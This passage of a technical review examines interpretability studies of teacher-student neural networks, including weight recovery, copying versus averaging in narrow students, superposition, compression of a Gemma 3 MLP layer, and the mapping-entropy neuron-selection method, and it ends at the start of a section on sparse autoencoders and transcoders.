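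They also applied the method to 15 teachers trained on images, each with one hidden layer. The cosine distance in this selection of results is 1 minus the cosine similarity, averaged over neurons:

| Training data | Activation function | Teacher neurons | Recovered neurons | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | softplus + sigmoid | 256 | 258 | 0.0002 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 72 | 0.0005 |
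| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) | softplus | 64 | 82 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 68 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 123 | 0.0024 |

The excess was less than 10% for only ten of the 15 teachers, although the abstract of *Expand-and-Cluster* gives that figure for the method. For the ReLU teacher trained on CIFAR-10, the excess was 92%. The small cosine distances suggest that the method still found that teacher's own neurons, so its main error was reporting many extra ones. An interpretability method with the same result would have high recall but poor precision.

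The students don't always need the teacher's training data. In one test, the teacher had learned MNIST digits, but the students saw only FashionMNIST images and the teacher's outputs for them. The reconstruction matched the teacher about as well as in the other tests, with 11% too many neurons. In another test, the method rebuilt a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, but added four extra neurons to the last hidden layer.

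Simply pruning a wide student didn't work as well. Martinelli and colleagues tried three pruning methods on a teacher trained on MNIST, and none produced a network with both the teacher's size and a low loss. Their own method is limited mainly by the computation needed to reach such low losses, and they have tested it only on small networks.

### Choosing inputs for larger teachers

In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) found that Expand-and-Cluster failed when they doubled the width of an MNIST teacher from 256 to 512 neurons. The larger teacher has about 407,000 weights and biases, but the students had only 60,000 images to learn from. The students fitted the teacher's outputs on those images with a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴. On FashionMNIST images, their error was about 5,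 which shows that they had not learned the teacher's weights.

Beiser and colleagues then had the teacher label modified images as well. These are the results for the 512-neuron teacher:

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Average cosine distance | Worst neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images | 60,000 | 0.715 | 0.90 |
| MNIST with random rotations | 180,000 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| Grids of image patches | 180,000 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
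| MNIST with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |
| Grids with one-sided noise | 180,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Beiser and colleagues conclude that rotations, flips and ordinary noise bring little or no improvement. This understates the benefit of rotations if we judge by the average, which improved greatly. But at least one neuron was still almost unrelated to its counterpart, so the reconstruction was incomplete.

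One-sided noise adds a random number between 0 and 1 to every pixel in one copy of an image, and subtracts such a number from every pixel in another copy. Ordinary noise, with values between −1 and 1, largely cancels out when a neuron adds up hundreds of pixels. For a neuron with a weight of 0.01 on each of 784 pixels, ordinary noise typically changes the weighted sum by about 0.16, whereas one-sided noise shifts it by about 3.9 in either direction. Real neurons have both positive and negative weights, so the shift is usually smaller. Still, Beiser and colleagues measured more variation in the teacher's weighted sums with one-sided noise. They argue that students can learn a neuron's weights only from inputs that move its weighted sum through the curved part of the activation function. One-sided noise resembles Tian's shifted copies, but it needs three inputs per image instead of over a thousand.

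They also tested teachers trained on only 5,000 images. Without modified images, they could recover teachers with up to 32 neurons. Adding one-sided noise raised the limit to 256. To recover the 512-neuron teacher, they had to combine the noise with grids, new images made of nine patches from existing ones. This teacher has about 80 parameters per original image, which they describe as "up to 100" times more parameters than data points. The method needs fewer original images but not fewer queries, because the teacher still had to label 180,000 inputs.

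### When the loss is small but not zero

In practice, students stop training at a small positive loss, which doesn't always guarantee that their neurons nearly match the teacher's. Şimşek and colleagues' theorem applies only when the loss is exactly zero. Tian's allows some error, but it must be very small on every example. The averaged student from the earlier worked example has neurons that match no particular teacher neuron, yet its output is typically off by only about 0.15.

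Even at a much smaller loss, the student can lack one of the teacher's neurons if that neuron contributes little. In a network with error-function activations, suppose a teacher neuron has an output weight of 0.01 and a weight vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to those of all the other neurons. Leaving it out raises the expected error by only 0.000017, so a student with an error of 0.0001 could lack five such neurons.

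Beiser and colleagues conclude that training loss poorly predicts whether they can recover a teacher's weights. Their comparison of the 256-neuron and 512-neuron teachers is weak evidence for this, because the students' loss was about a hundred times higher for the larger teacher. The experiments with rotated and flipped images are more convincing, since recovery failed even though the students reached fairly low training losses. The students' error on a different kind of image was more informative than their training loss.

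Low-loss students can also contain pairs of neurons that resemble a cancelling group but do useful work. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that gradient descent often leads two neurons to nearly equal incoming weights while their output weights grow in opposite directions. A simple case is

50g(1.01x) − 50g(0.99x) ≈ x g′(x)

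where g′ is the slope of g. The output weights add up to zero and the incoming weights are almost equal, so a program that removes cancelling pairs might delete both neurons. With softplus, however, the pair outputs about 1.76 for x = 2. Together the neurons compute a gated linear unit, a linear function multiplied by a gate that depends on the input, which neither neuron computes alone.

During such training the loss keeps falling, but so slowly that the student appears to have finished. Martinelli and colleagues found these pairs with several smooth activation functions and in networks with up to three hidden layers. Most of their targets were mathematical functions that the networks could only approximate, so it is unclear how often such pairs appear in students wide enough to copy their teacher exactly.

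## Students narrower than their teacher

A student that matches its teacher perfectly usually has to contain a copy of every teacher neuron. A student with fewer neurons than its teacher can't do that, so some error remains however long it trains. It can copy some teacher neurons and ignore the others, or use one neuron as an average of several teacher neurons. It can also use superposition, in which several student neurons together compute each teacher neuron's function and each student neuron helps compute many of these functions.

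### Copying and averaging

*Should Under-parameterized Student Networks Copy or Average Teacher Weights?* (Şimşek, Bendjeddou and colleagues, 2023) compares the first two options for networks like Saad and Solla's. The inputs are Gaussian, and the teacher has M neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1 and output weights of 1. The student has K < M neurons, and its output weights can also change.

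If the student has only one neuron, its best weight vector points along the sum of all the teacher's vectors. For the error function, the vector has length 1/√(2M − 1) and the output weight is M. With the error defined as half the mean squared difference, what remains is

M/6 − (M²/π) arcsin(1/(2M))

For M = 2 this is 0.012, the error of the averaged student in the earlier worked example. That student's two neurons were identical, so a single neuron with twice the output weight can replace them.

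A student with more neurons can divide the teacher's neurons into groups and assign one of its own neurons to each group. A group of one gives a copy, and a larger group gives an average. The errors of the groups add up, because the error function is odd and neurons with perpendicular weight vectors therefore have uncorrelated activations. For a teacher with four neurons and a student with two, the formula gives these results:

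| Student's two neurons | Expected error | Variance explained | MMCS | Teacher neurons matched at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two copies, the other two teacher neurons ignored | 0.333 | 50% | 0.50 | 2 of 4 |
| one average of all four, one silent neuron | 0.028 | 95.7% | 0.50 | 0 of 4 |
| two averages of two | 0.023 | 96.5% | 0.71 | 4 of 4 |
| one copy, one average of three | 0.020 | 97.0% | 0.68 | 1 of 4 |

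Averaging works so well because the error function is almost linear over the typical range of a weighted sum. A straight line explains 95.5% of the variance in one teacher neuron's activation, and a sum of linear functions is also linear, so a single neuron with small incoming weights can approximate it. A student that ignores a teacher neuron loses the linear part of that neuron's output too.

The best option puts all the averaging into one neuron. Adding a second teacher neuron to a group raises the error by 0.0116, a third by 0.0087 and a fourth by 0.0081, so enlarging an existing group adds less error than starting another. Şimşek and colleagues prove that, for any K < M, the lowest error among all such divisions comes from K − 1 exact copies and one average of the remaining teacher neurons. They also prove that the gradient is zero at every such division, so training could stop there.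 They do not prove that no other kind of solution is better, but they conjecture this for sufficiently narrow students.

In their simulations, the outcome depended on the ratio of the student's width to the teacher's. Below about 0.46, students always reached the solution with K − 1 copies and one average. Above about 0.6, every student neuron approximately copied a different teacher neuron, and between these ratios either outcome occurred. The approximate copies had the lower error only above about 0.75, so between 0.6 and 0.75 training always ended in the worse of the two solutions.

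Exact copies of eight neurons from a nine-neuron teacher would leave an error of 0.167. The trained eight-neuron student's error is below 0.0116, the error of the best copy-average solution. Its small deviations from exact copying therefore remove at least 93% of the error that the missing ninth neuron would cause. A match score would count eight neurons as recovered and one as lost, although the student reproduces most of the ninth neuron's effect on the output.

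ReLU students reached similar solutions, but their copies were less exact. The theory also does not cover teachers whose neurons overlap or differ in output weight, or inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Şimşek and colleagues list all of these as open questions.

### Teacher neurons of unequal importance

Averaging teacher neurons is a good strategy only if the activation function has a large linear component. For example, the function y⁴ − 6y² + 3 has no correlation with any linear or quadratic function of a Gaussian y. If the teacher has two neurons with this activation function, a student neuron halfway between them, with a weight vector of length 1, explains only 12.5% of the output variance, while a copy of either teacher neuron explains 50%.

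Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study functions of this type, which are even and have no quadratic part. In their main example, the teacher's output weights decrease, with the pth weight proportional to p^(−β). They prove that a student with m neurons recovers the m most important teacher neurons, give or take a logarithmic factor. The time needed to learn the pth neuron grows as p^β, so for β = 1 the hundredth takes about a hundred times as long as the first. The error from the teacher neurons it misses shrinks as m^(1−2β) if β is above ½, so for β = 1 doubling the student's width halves this error.

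A student can fail to recover a teacher neuron because it has too little data, even if it is wide enough. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, consider a student that learns from a limited number of noisy examples. Their calculation, which is not rigorous but agrees with simulations, predicts that each teacher neuron abruptly becomes recoverable once there are enough examples, starting with the most important neurons. For β = 1, four times as many examples make about twice as many neurons recoverable, until all of them are. In one experiment with a 100-neuron teacher and 40,000 examples, a narrower student had a lower test error than a full-width one. Nguyen and Barbier attribute this to overfitting, since the wider student also fits directions that the data can't determine.

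### Computing in superposition

A single student neuron computes each copy or average. Superposition instead relies on sparsity, since several teacher neurons can share the same student neurons without much interference if few of them are active at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argued that networks can perform computations this way as well as store features. Small trained networks that clearly compute this way have been hard to find.

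*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a candidate in which 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. This is equivalent to imitating a teacher with 100 ReLU neurons, each with its own input and output. The simplest solution computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, which suggested superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different cause. The network's architecture mixed the inputs slightly, which in effect added a small linear term to the targets. The network gained its advantage by fitting that term. With clean targets and sparse inputs, it no longer beat the simple solution.

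Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then used clean targets but changed the loss from the square of the error to its fourth power. This change can favor spreading error across outputs over concentrating it in one. For example, an error of 0.5 on one output and none on another gives a total of 0.25 when squared, while errors of 0.4 on both give 0.32. With fourth powers, the even spread has the lower total, 0.051 compared with 0.063.

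Under squared error, the network again learned half the functions and ignored the rest. Under the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, with a fourth-power loss about 28 times lower than the simple solution's. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions. Every other exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect. To test the mechanism, the researchers moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons belonging to another. The largest output was then always the one for the second input, so the choice of neurons identifies the function.

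Based on the reported weights, a student neuron's incoming vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with each input it handles. A weight-based score with a threshold of 0.7 would therefore find none of the 100 teacher neurons, even though the student approximates all of their functions.

### Compressing a layer of Gemma

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested narrow students on a real language model. Their teacher was the MLP in layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, the part of the layer that contains its 10,240 neurons. The students had the same architecture and between 1,280 and 10,240 neurons. Each student trained for 80,000 steps of 4,096 tokens to reproduce the MLP's outputs on educational web text.

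The neurons are gated, meaning that each multiplies two functions of the input with separate weight vectors. At high activations, a neuron responds mainly to the sum or the difference of these vectors, so Shabalin and Piotrowski use the sum and the difference as its incoming vectors. They count matches as they did for transcoders, with a threshold of 0.7.

The highest possible share in the table is the limit if each student neuron matches at most one teacher neuron. The last column divides the actual share by this limit.

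| Student neurons | Teacher neurons matched | Highest possible share | Student neurons that are copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 100% | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 50% | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 25% | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 12.5% | 7% |

Even the full-width student missed more than a quarter of the teacher's neurons, and at a threshold of 0.9 it matched only 52.2%. It had enough neurons to match them all, so these misses were due to the difficulty of training. Tian's students had the same problem when they were only as wide as their teacher.

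As well as having fewer neurons, the narrower students used a smaller share of them as copies, which is the opposite of what the copy-average theory predicts. One likely reason is that Gemma's neurons violate the theory's assumptions. The layer has 2,560 inputs, so at most 2,560 of its 10,240 incoming vectors could be perpendicular to one another.

As the students got narrower, their outputs deteriorated much less than their neuron matches. The unexplained share of the output variance rose from 0.023 for the widest student to 0.152 for the narrowest. The narrowest student therefore reproduced about 85% of the variance while matching fewer than 1% of the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that the narrow students are starting to use superposition. Averaging would also produce this pattern, as would a teacher whose output depends mostly on a few strong neurons.

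### Which neurons survive

The strongest predictor of a match was a neuron's activation energy, the mean square of its activation over tokens not used in training. If a neuron's contribution is uncorrelated with those of the other neurons, leaving it out adds error equal to its energy times the squared length of its outgoing vector. Training should therefore favour neurons with high energy, much as the student networks in Ren and colleagues' work recover the teacher neurons with the largest output weights.

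Energy varied by four orders of magnitude across the layer, and it predicted matches better in narrower students. Its AUC was 0.73, 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94 from the widest student to the narrowest, where 0.5 would be chance.

Shabalin and Piotrowski see this as consistent with the idea that networks represent the most frequent features first. But energy depends on strength as well as frequency. A neuron with an activation of 10 on 1% of tokens has the same energy as one with an activation of 1 on every token, so a rare feature can survive if it is strong enough.

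### Measuring what unmatched neurons still do

To look for neurons that the student represents without copying, Shabalin and Piotrowski measured whether the student's output changes when a teacher neuron becomes active. For each teacher neuron, they divided the tokens into those on which it was among the layer's 32 most active neurons and all the others. They then measured the layer's output along the neuron's outgoing vector:

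separation = (mean on the neuron's active tokens − mean on the other tokens) / standard deviation

They calculated this separation for both the teacher's and the student's output, and counted a neuron as represented if the student's separation was at least 70% of the teacher's.

In the student with 2,560 neurons, 9% of teacher neurons were represented with a match in the weights, and about 7% were represented without one. (The 9% is higher than the 6.3% in the table because this comparison uses a more lenient match.) A weight-based score therefore missed nearly half of the represented neurons. About 84% of the teacher's neurons were not represented at all by this standard.

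The evidence that the 7% are stored in superposition is only moderate. In the regression test described earlier, the median R² was 0.62 for neurons with high separation but no close match, compared with 0.53 for neurons of similar energy that had neither. The researchers acknowledge that the regression distinguishes the groups poorly. Separation is also the stricter test, because neurons that pass it can almost always be predicted from the student, but many predictable neurons fail it.

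Separation can be split into contributions from individual student neurons, which made it possible to trace the bracket neuron, teacher neuron 4300, to several punctuation neurons in the student. One of these, the dash neuron, contributed +3.1, which would have been enough to create the separation by itself. The bracket neuron was among the teacher's 32 most active neurons on 87 of the 100 tokens where the dash neuron fired most strongly. The label "fires on dashes" would be accurate for this student neuron but would omit that it also performs part of the bracket neuron's function.

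### Compressing sparse neurons into dense ones

In Gemma, the teacher's neurons are often polysemantic, so it is hard to tell whether compression mixed features that had been separate. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by using their Sparse Transformer, whose neurons are mostly readable. They compressed its third layer from 8,192 neurons, only 8 of which are active at a time, to 1,024 neurons with no limit on how many can be active. The narrowest Gemma student had the same eightfold compression. They trained the 1,024-neuron student only on the layer's inputs and outputs, and its normalised squared error was 0.078.

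To find which student neurons represented each teacher neuron, the researchers averaged every student neuron's activation over the inputs on which that teacher neuron was active. They scaled these averages to add up to 1 and found that about 20 student neurons made up 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons made up 80% of the total for each student neuron.

Korznikov and colleagues regard this asymmetry as the signature of superposition, but most of it follows from the widths alone. If 8,192 teacher neurons have 20 links each, the 1,024 student neurons must have 160 links each on average. A neuron in either network is therefore linked to about 2% of the neurons in the other. This small share is more informative than the asymmetry, because a teacher neuron spread evenly over the student would need 819 student neurons to reach 80%.

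The links also measure only which neurons are active together, so they can't show which student neurons compute a given teacher neuron's function. When one teacher neuron is active, seven others usually are too, so its average also includes the student neurons that respond to those seven. The same problem affects the finding that teacher neurons which often fire together map to similar sets of student neurons. Two teacher neurons that always fired together would have identical averages by definition, even if the student computed their functions separately.

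Individual student neurons look polysemantic. The four teacher neurons most strongly linked to student neuron 310, for example, have unrelated roles. One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts, another fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time, a third promotes verbs after "they", and the fourth promotes "again" or "in" after "together".

The student neurons' weights are related to those of the teacher neurons they are linked to, which is evidence of a connection beyond their joint activity. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of all the teacher neurons, weighting each by the strength of its link to the student neuron, and compared the result with the student neuron's own weight vector. The cosine similarity was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the links, and this held for both incoming and outgoing vectors.

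They go further and describe a student neuron's weights as a linear combination of the features it encodes. But with 8,192 teacher vectors in 256 dimensions, almost any vector is a linear combination of teacher vectors. The experiment supports the narrower claim that one particular combination predicts part of the student's weights. At a cosine of 0.60, this combination accounts for 36% of a weight vector's squared length.

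### Lost features and shared features

The students in both distillations reproduce most of the teacher's output without a one-to-one match between neurons. In the second, at most one in eight teacher neurons could have had its own student neuron. A low match score in such a student may mean either that a feature is gone or that several neurons represent it together.

The size of the cosine doesn't show whether the student has kept the teacher's separate functions. In the small example, where one student neuron copies a teacher neuron and another averages three, each of those three has a cosine of 0.58 with the neuron that replaces them, but the differences between them are lost. In the network trained by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the typical cosine is only about 0.3, yet all 100 functions remain available at the output.

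A low output error doesn't show that a student has kept all of its teacher's neurons, because losing a weak neuron barely raises the error. The narrow Gemma students could have lost thousands of features and still explained most of the variance.

This affects how to interpret the results when such a student is used to test an interpretability method. If an SAE trained on the student's activations fails to find the bracket neuron, it may have missed a feature that several punctuation neurons share. But it can't find any one of three averaged neurons, because the student doesn't represent them separately.

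## A neuron-selection method tested with a teacher and then without one

A student wider than its teacher can contain several copies of each teacher neuron, so someone trying to understand the student could start by picking one copy of each. Mele and colleagues try to do this with mapping entropy, which measures how much information is lost when only some of the neurons are kept. The method uses the hidden neurons' activations but no labels, gradients or output errors. They test it first on students with a known teacher, then on a network whose neurons fall into two known classes, and finally on a digit classifier for which they have no reference to check the selection against.

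### How mapping entropy works

The measure comes from the simulation of large molecules, where researchers save effort by tracking only some of the atoms. Giulini, Menichetti and colleagues (2020), in *An information theory-based approach for optimal model reduction of biomolecules*, used it to choose which atoms to keep. Mele and colleagues apply it to the K neurons of a hidden layer:

1. Run the network on many inputs and replace each hidden activation with its sign. Every input then gives a pattern of K plus and minus signs.
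2. Count how often each pattern φ occurs. Its share of the inputs is p(φ).
3. Choose which neurons to keep, and ignore the signs of the others. Patterns that agree on the kept neurons now look the same and form a group.
4. Spread each group's total share evenly over the patterns in it. This gives every pattern a reconstructed share p̄(φ).

The mapping entropy measures how far the reconstructed shares are from the real ones:

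S = Σ p(φ) ln[ p(φ) / p̄(φ) ]

S is zero if the reconstruction is exact and positive otherwise. For a given number of kept neurons, the method looks for the subset with the lowest S. In a layer of ten neurons, Mele and colleagues could try every subset. For larger layers they used simulated annealing, which repeatedly swaps a kept neuron for a discarded one and gradually becomes less likely to accept swaps that raise S.

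Step 4 counts only patterns that occur in the data. *Low-resolution descriptions of model neural activity reveal hidden features* (Aldrigo, Menichetti and Potestio, 2024) adopted this rule when applying the measure to an earlier kind of neural network. *Emergent information from low-resolution representations* (Mele, 2026), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the study, also uses it. The rule has a large effect when neurons are copies of one another.

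### An example with three neurons

Suppose neurons A and B are exact copies, and neuron C does something else. Over 1,000 inputs, four patterns occur:

| A | B | C | Inputs | Real share | Reconstructed from A and C | Reconstructed from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | 400 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| + | + | − | 200 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| − | − | + | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| − | − | − | 300 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

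A and C together distinguish all four patterns, so S = 0. A and B can't distinguish the first pattern from the second or the third from the fourth, so

S = 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.086

The method therefore keeps C and only one of the copies, as it should.

Now suppose A and B are only near-copies that agree on 900 of the 1,000 inputs, while C is plus or minus equally often whatever A and B do. All eight patterns occur. The four in which A and B agree have 225 inputs each, and the other four have 25 each. If we keep A and B, each group contains two patterns that really are equally frequent, so S = 0. If we keep A and C, each group combines a pattern that has 225 inputs with one that has 25, and the reconstruction gives both 125. Then

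S = 0.9 ln(225/125) + 0.1 ln(25/125) ≈ 0.37

The method now keeps both near-copies and discards C, the only neuron with independent information. It can discard C without penalty because spreading the shares evenly is the right guess for a neuron that behaves like an independent coin toss. The same guess is a bad one for B, which nearly always agrees with A.

Holtzman, Giulini and Potestio (2022), in *Making sense of complex systems through resolution, relevance, and mapping entropy*, derive a formula that makes this preference more general:

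S = H(kept) − H(all) + Σ P(Φ) ln Ω(Φ)

H is the entropy of the patterns, which is higher when they are more varied. P(Φ) is the total share of the group of patterns whose kept signs are Φ, and Ω(Φ) is the number of observed patterns in that group. H(all) is the same for every subset. Aldrigo and colleagues point out that, with enough data, the last term depends only on how many neurons are kept. The best subset of a given size is then the one whose own patterns vary least.

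Both groups had seen this preference in systems with known structure. Holtzman and colleagues simulated 20 independent units, ten fair coins and ten biased towards one side. The best subsets of ten contained nine biased units and one fair one, because the tenth biased unit never changed and keeping it would have gained nothing. Aldrigo and colleagues used Hopfield networks, which store patterns in the strengths of the connections between neurons. One network had ten neurons in two blocks of five, with strong connections within each block and none between blocks. The best subsets of three came entirely from one block.

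### Students with a known teacher

Mele and colleagues use soft committee machines with perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1. They scale the student's output weights so that five student copies of a teacher neuron together contribute as much as the original. A student with five copies of every teacher neuron therefore reproduces the teacher's output exactly, and training brings the student close to this solution.

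In the hand-built students, each neuron's weight vector is

J = √(1 − η²) B + η v

where B is the vector of its teacher neuron and v is a random vector of length 1, perpendicular to the teacher's vectors. The mismatch parameter η is 0 for an exact copy and 1 for an unrelated neuron. The cosine similarity of J and B is √(1 − η²), so it is still 0.995 at η = 0.1. For trained students, Mele and colleagues calculate an effective η from each neuron's largest overlap with a teacher neuron and average it over the student.

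Every student neuron belongs to one teacher neuron, so the experimenters can check whether the kept neurons cover the whole teacher. They use a balance index:

Δ = (1 − largest share) / (1 − 1/M)

M is the number of teacher neurons, and the largest share is the highest fraction of kept neurons that belong to the same teacher neuron. With two teacher neurons and four kept neurons, Δ is 1 if two kept neurons belong to each teacher neuron, 0.5 if three belong to one and one to the other, and 0 if all four belong to the same one.

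A Δ of 1 guarantees that every teacher neuron has a representative, but slightly lower values don't. Suppose the method keeps ten neurons from a student whose teacher has five. Δ is 0.875 whether the ten are split among the teacher neurons as 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 or as 3, 3, 3, 1, 0, although the second split misses a teacher neuron.

| | M = 2, K = 10 | M = 5, K = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs analysed | 30,000 | 100,000 |
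| Search for the best subset | every subset | simulated annealing |
| Smallest balanced selection, exact copies | 2 neurons | 5 neurons |
| Smallest balanced selection, trained student | 4 neurons | 15 neurons |

With exact copies, the method keeps one representative of each teacher neuron, which is the ideal answer. Mele and colleagues call this non-trivial because the method has no access to the teacher. But its success in this set-up depends on sampling noise. The signs of two perpendicular teacher neurons are independent, and each is equally likely to be plus or minus. With unlimited data, the four possible sign patterns would be equally frequent and every subset would have S = 0, including a pair of duplicates. In a sample of 30,000 inputs, the frequencies differ slightly by chance, so a pair of duplicates has an expected S of about 0.00003. A balanced pair still has exactly zero, so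 the method ranks the two correctly, but by a tiny margin.

In the hand-built students with two teacher neurons, the best pair was balanced, with one copy of each teacher neuron, only when the copies were exact (η = 0). By η ≈ 0.1, both kept neurons were copies of the same teacher neuron. The trained students had an η of about 0.04, and their results fell on the same curves as those of the hand-built students. The cosine similarity at η = 0.04 is 0.9992, so any of the usual match scores would count every student neuron as an almost perfect copy. Yet the best pair in the smaller trained student missed one of the two teacher neurons.

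The example with near-copies explains why. At η = 0.04, two copies of the same teacher neuron have different signs on about 1.8% of inputs. These rare disagreements create new patterns, and the reconstruction gives them the same probability as the common ones unless the method keeps both copies. A selection of four can include two copies of each teacher neuron, preserving the agreement within both groups, which is probably why balance returns at that size. In the larger student, selections of about ten neurons still over-represented some teacher neurons, and a balanced selection required three copies of each.

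Mele and colleagues conclude that mapping entropy measures statistical distinguishability, not functional equivalence with the teacher. Two slightly different copies do almost the same job in the network, but their signs are not interchangeable, so the method needs more neurons to capture the variation. They think the extra neurons indicate how far the student is from exact copying and are not just a failure. This reading fits the growth in the size of the balanced selections, but it fits the unbalanced pairs less well, because two copies of one teacher neuron are much harder to tell apart than copies of different ones.

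This is a serious limitation for someone who wants a list of the student's features, and it was found only because the teacher was known. Without the teacher's vectors, the unbalanced pair would have been known only as the pair with the lowest mapping entropy. The test covers only an easy case, in which the teacher's neurons were perpendicular and equally important and each student neuron copied just one of them, so the results don't show how the method handles polysemantic neurons.

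### Two known classes of neurons

For the second test, Mele and colleagues used a task from Ingrosso and Goldt's *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022). The network has to tell apart two classes of input. Each input is a row of 50 numbers whose ends join to form a ring. Nearby numbers tend to be similar, and this similarity extends further in one class (correlation length 7.5) than in the other (correlation length 2). To make an input, the researchers draw a smooth random curve, multiply it by 15 and apply the error function. This pushes most values towards one of two extremes and creates sharp edges.

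A network with 30 hidden neurons develops two kinds of neuron on this task. Fifteen are localised, with large weights on a small stretch of the ring, and fifteen are oscillatory, with weights that alternate in sign over a long stretch. Ingrosso and Goldt had found that localised neurons don't appear if the inputs are Gaussian. Mele and colleagues separate the two kinds with the inverse participation ratio of a neuron's weights wⱼ:

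IPR = Σ wⱼ⁴ / (Σ wⱼ²)²

The ratio is 1 if only one of the 50 weights is nonzero, 0.2 if five are nonzero and equal in size, and 0.02 if all 50 are equal in size.

This is a weaker reference than a teacher. The researchers know which class each neuron belongs to, but they found the classes in the trained network instead of specifying them beforehand. There is also no single correct selection, because either class alone can separate the two kinds of input.

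Early in training, after 100 passes through the data, the method kept almost only localised neurons, whatever the size of the selection. After 1,000 passes it still did so for very small selections. But localised neurons made up less than half of selections of six or seven, and from about ten neurons upwards the selections were almost entirely oscillatory. The change also shows in the mapping entropy of the two complete classes:

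| Passes through the data | All 15 localised neurons | All 15 oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| about 200 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.33 |

To check that the switch was not an artefact of the search, Mele and colleagues estimated how many of the roughly 155 million possible subsets of 15 neurons have each value of mapping entropy. They used Wang-Landau sampling, a method from statistical physics that explores both high and low values. The subsets with the lowest values were dominated by one class. After 300 passes, the low values formed two separate regions, one for each class, and later only the oscillatory region remained.

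Because the method never uses the weights, the experiment shows that the signs of the activations contain enough information to separate the classes. It can't show that the preferred class is more important. Mele and colleagues describe the single-class selections as coherent, but in the teacher-student test a selection from a single group had the worst possible balance. Single-class selections are more defensible in this experiment because each class can do the task alone, but the same tendency to keep statistically related neurons could produce both results.

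The neurons' biases may be another cause. During training, the oscillatory neurons develop positive biases and the localised ones negative biases. A large bias of either sign gives a neuron's activation the same sign nearly all the time, and mapping entropy favours such neurons, as in Holtzman and colleagues' simulation. Comparing how often the activations of each class of neuron change sign during training would help test this explanation.

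Mele and colleagues also removed every neuron the method had not selected and measured how accurately the remaining network classified new inputs. They first readjusted the output bias, because otherwise every reduced network would have put nearly all inputs in the same class. With 8 or 12 neurons left, the selected subsets were consistently more accurate than typical random subsets of the same size. The advantage shrank at 15 and 18 neurons and had practically disappeared at 22.

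Random subsets usually mix the two classes, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of choosing one class from the benefit of choosing particular neurons within it. Random subsets drawn from a single class would be a better baseline for measuring the benefit of choosing particular neurons.

### A digit classifier without a reference

The last test uses MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, shifted by random amounts to make the task harder. The network again has 30 hidden neurons, but there is no teacher and no known division into classes, so Mele and colleagues can judge a selection only by the accuracy of the reduced network.

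With two neurons left, every subset did poorly. Between about 3 and 12 neurons, the selected subset usually did much better than most random subsets and was often close to the best of them. With more neurons the advantage faded, since any two large subsets of a 30-neuron layer share many neurons. According to Mele's thesis, random subsets could do slightly better at the largest sizes.

This result links the statistics of the hidden layer to performance on a small but real task. It can't show whether the kept neurons correspond to different features or are again near-copies, because accuracy doesn't depend on which features a subset contains as long as the two digits remain distinguishable.

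Random choice is also a weak baseline. Mele and colleagues leave out comparisons with established pruning criteria, such as the size of the weights or the gradient of the loss, because they regard these as supervised and want to test what can be learned from the activations alone. That is a reasonable way to isolate the question, but it doesn't show whether the method is competitive for pruning. Their reason also applies less clearly to weight size, which anyone can read from a trained network without labels. Other simple criteria need only the activations, such as keeping the neurons whose signs vary most or those least correlated with one another. Comparing mapping entropy with these criteria would show whether the full pattern distribution adds anything to simple statistics.

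## Sparse dictionaries tested against known features and neurons

Mapping entropy selects from a layer's existing neurons. SAEs and transcoders learn a new and usually larger set of units, so they could in principle find features that share neurons. Researchers have tested both methods against known units, either directions planted in artificial activations or the readable neurons of a small language model. In many of these tests, the learned dictionary reproduced the activations well but contained few of the known units.

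### What the two methods compute

Let x be the input to a language model's MLP and y the MLP's output. An SAE trained on y computes

z = σ(W_enc y + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

and a transcoder computes

z = σ(W_in x + b_in)

ŷ = W_out z + b_out

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring ŷ close to y.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) found that transcoders perform at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and readability. Some transcoders add a linear term, W_skip x, to the output. According to *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025), this improves the approximation without lowering interpretability scores.

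The average number of active dictionary entries per input is called L0. Designs differ mainly in how they keep it low:

| Design | How it limits the active entries |
|---|---|
| L1 | adds a penalty on the total activation to the loss |
| TopK | keeps the K largest activations for each input |
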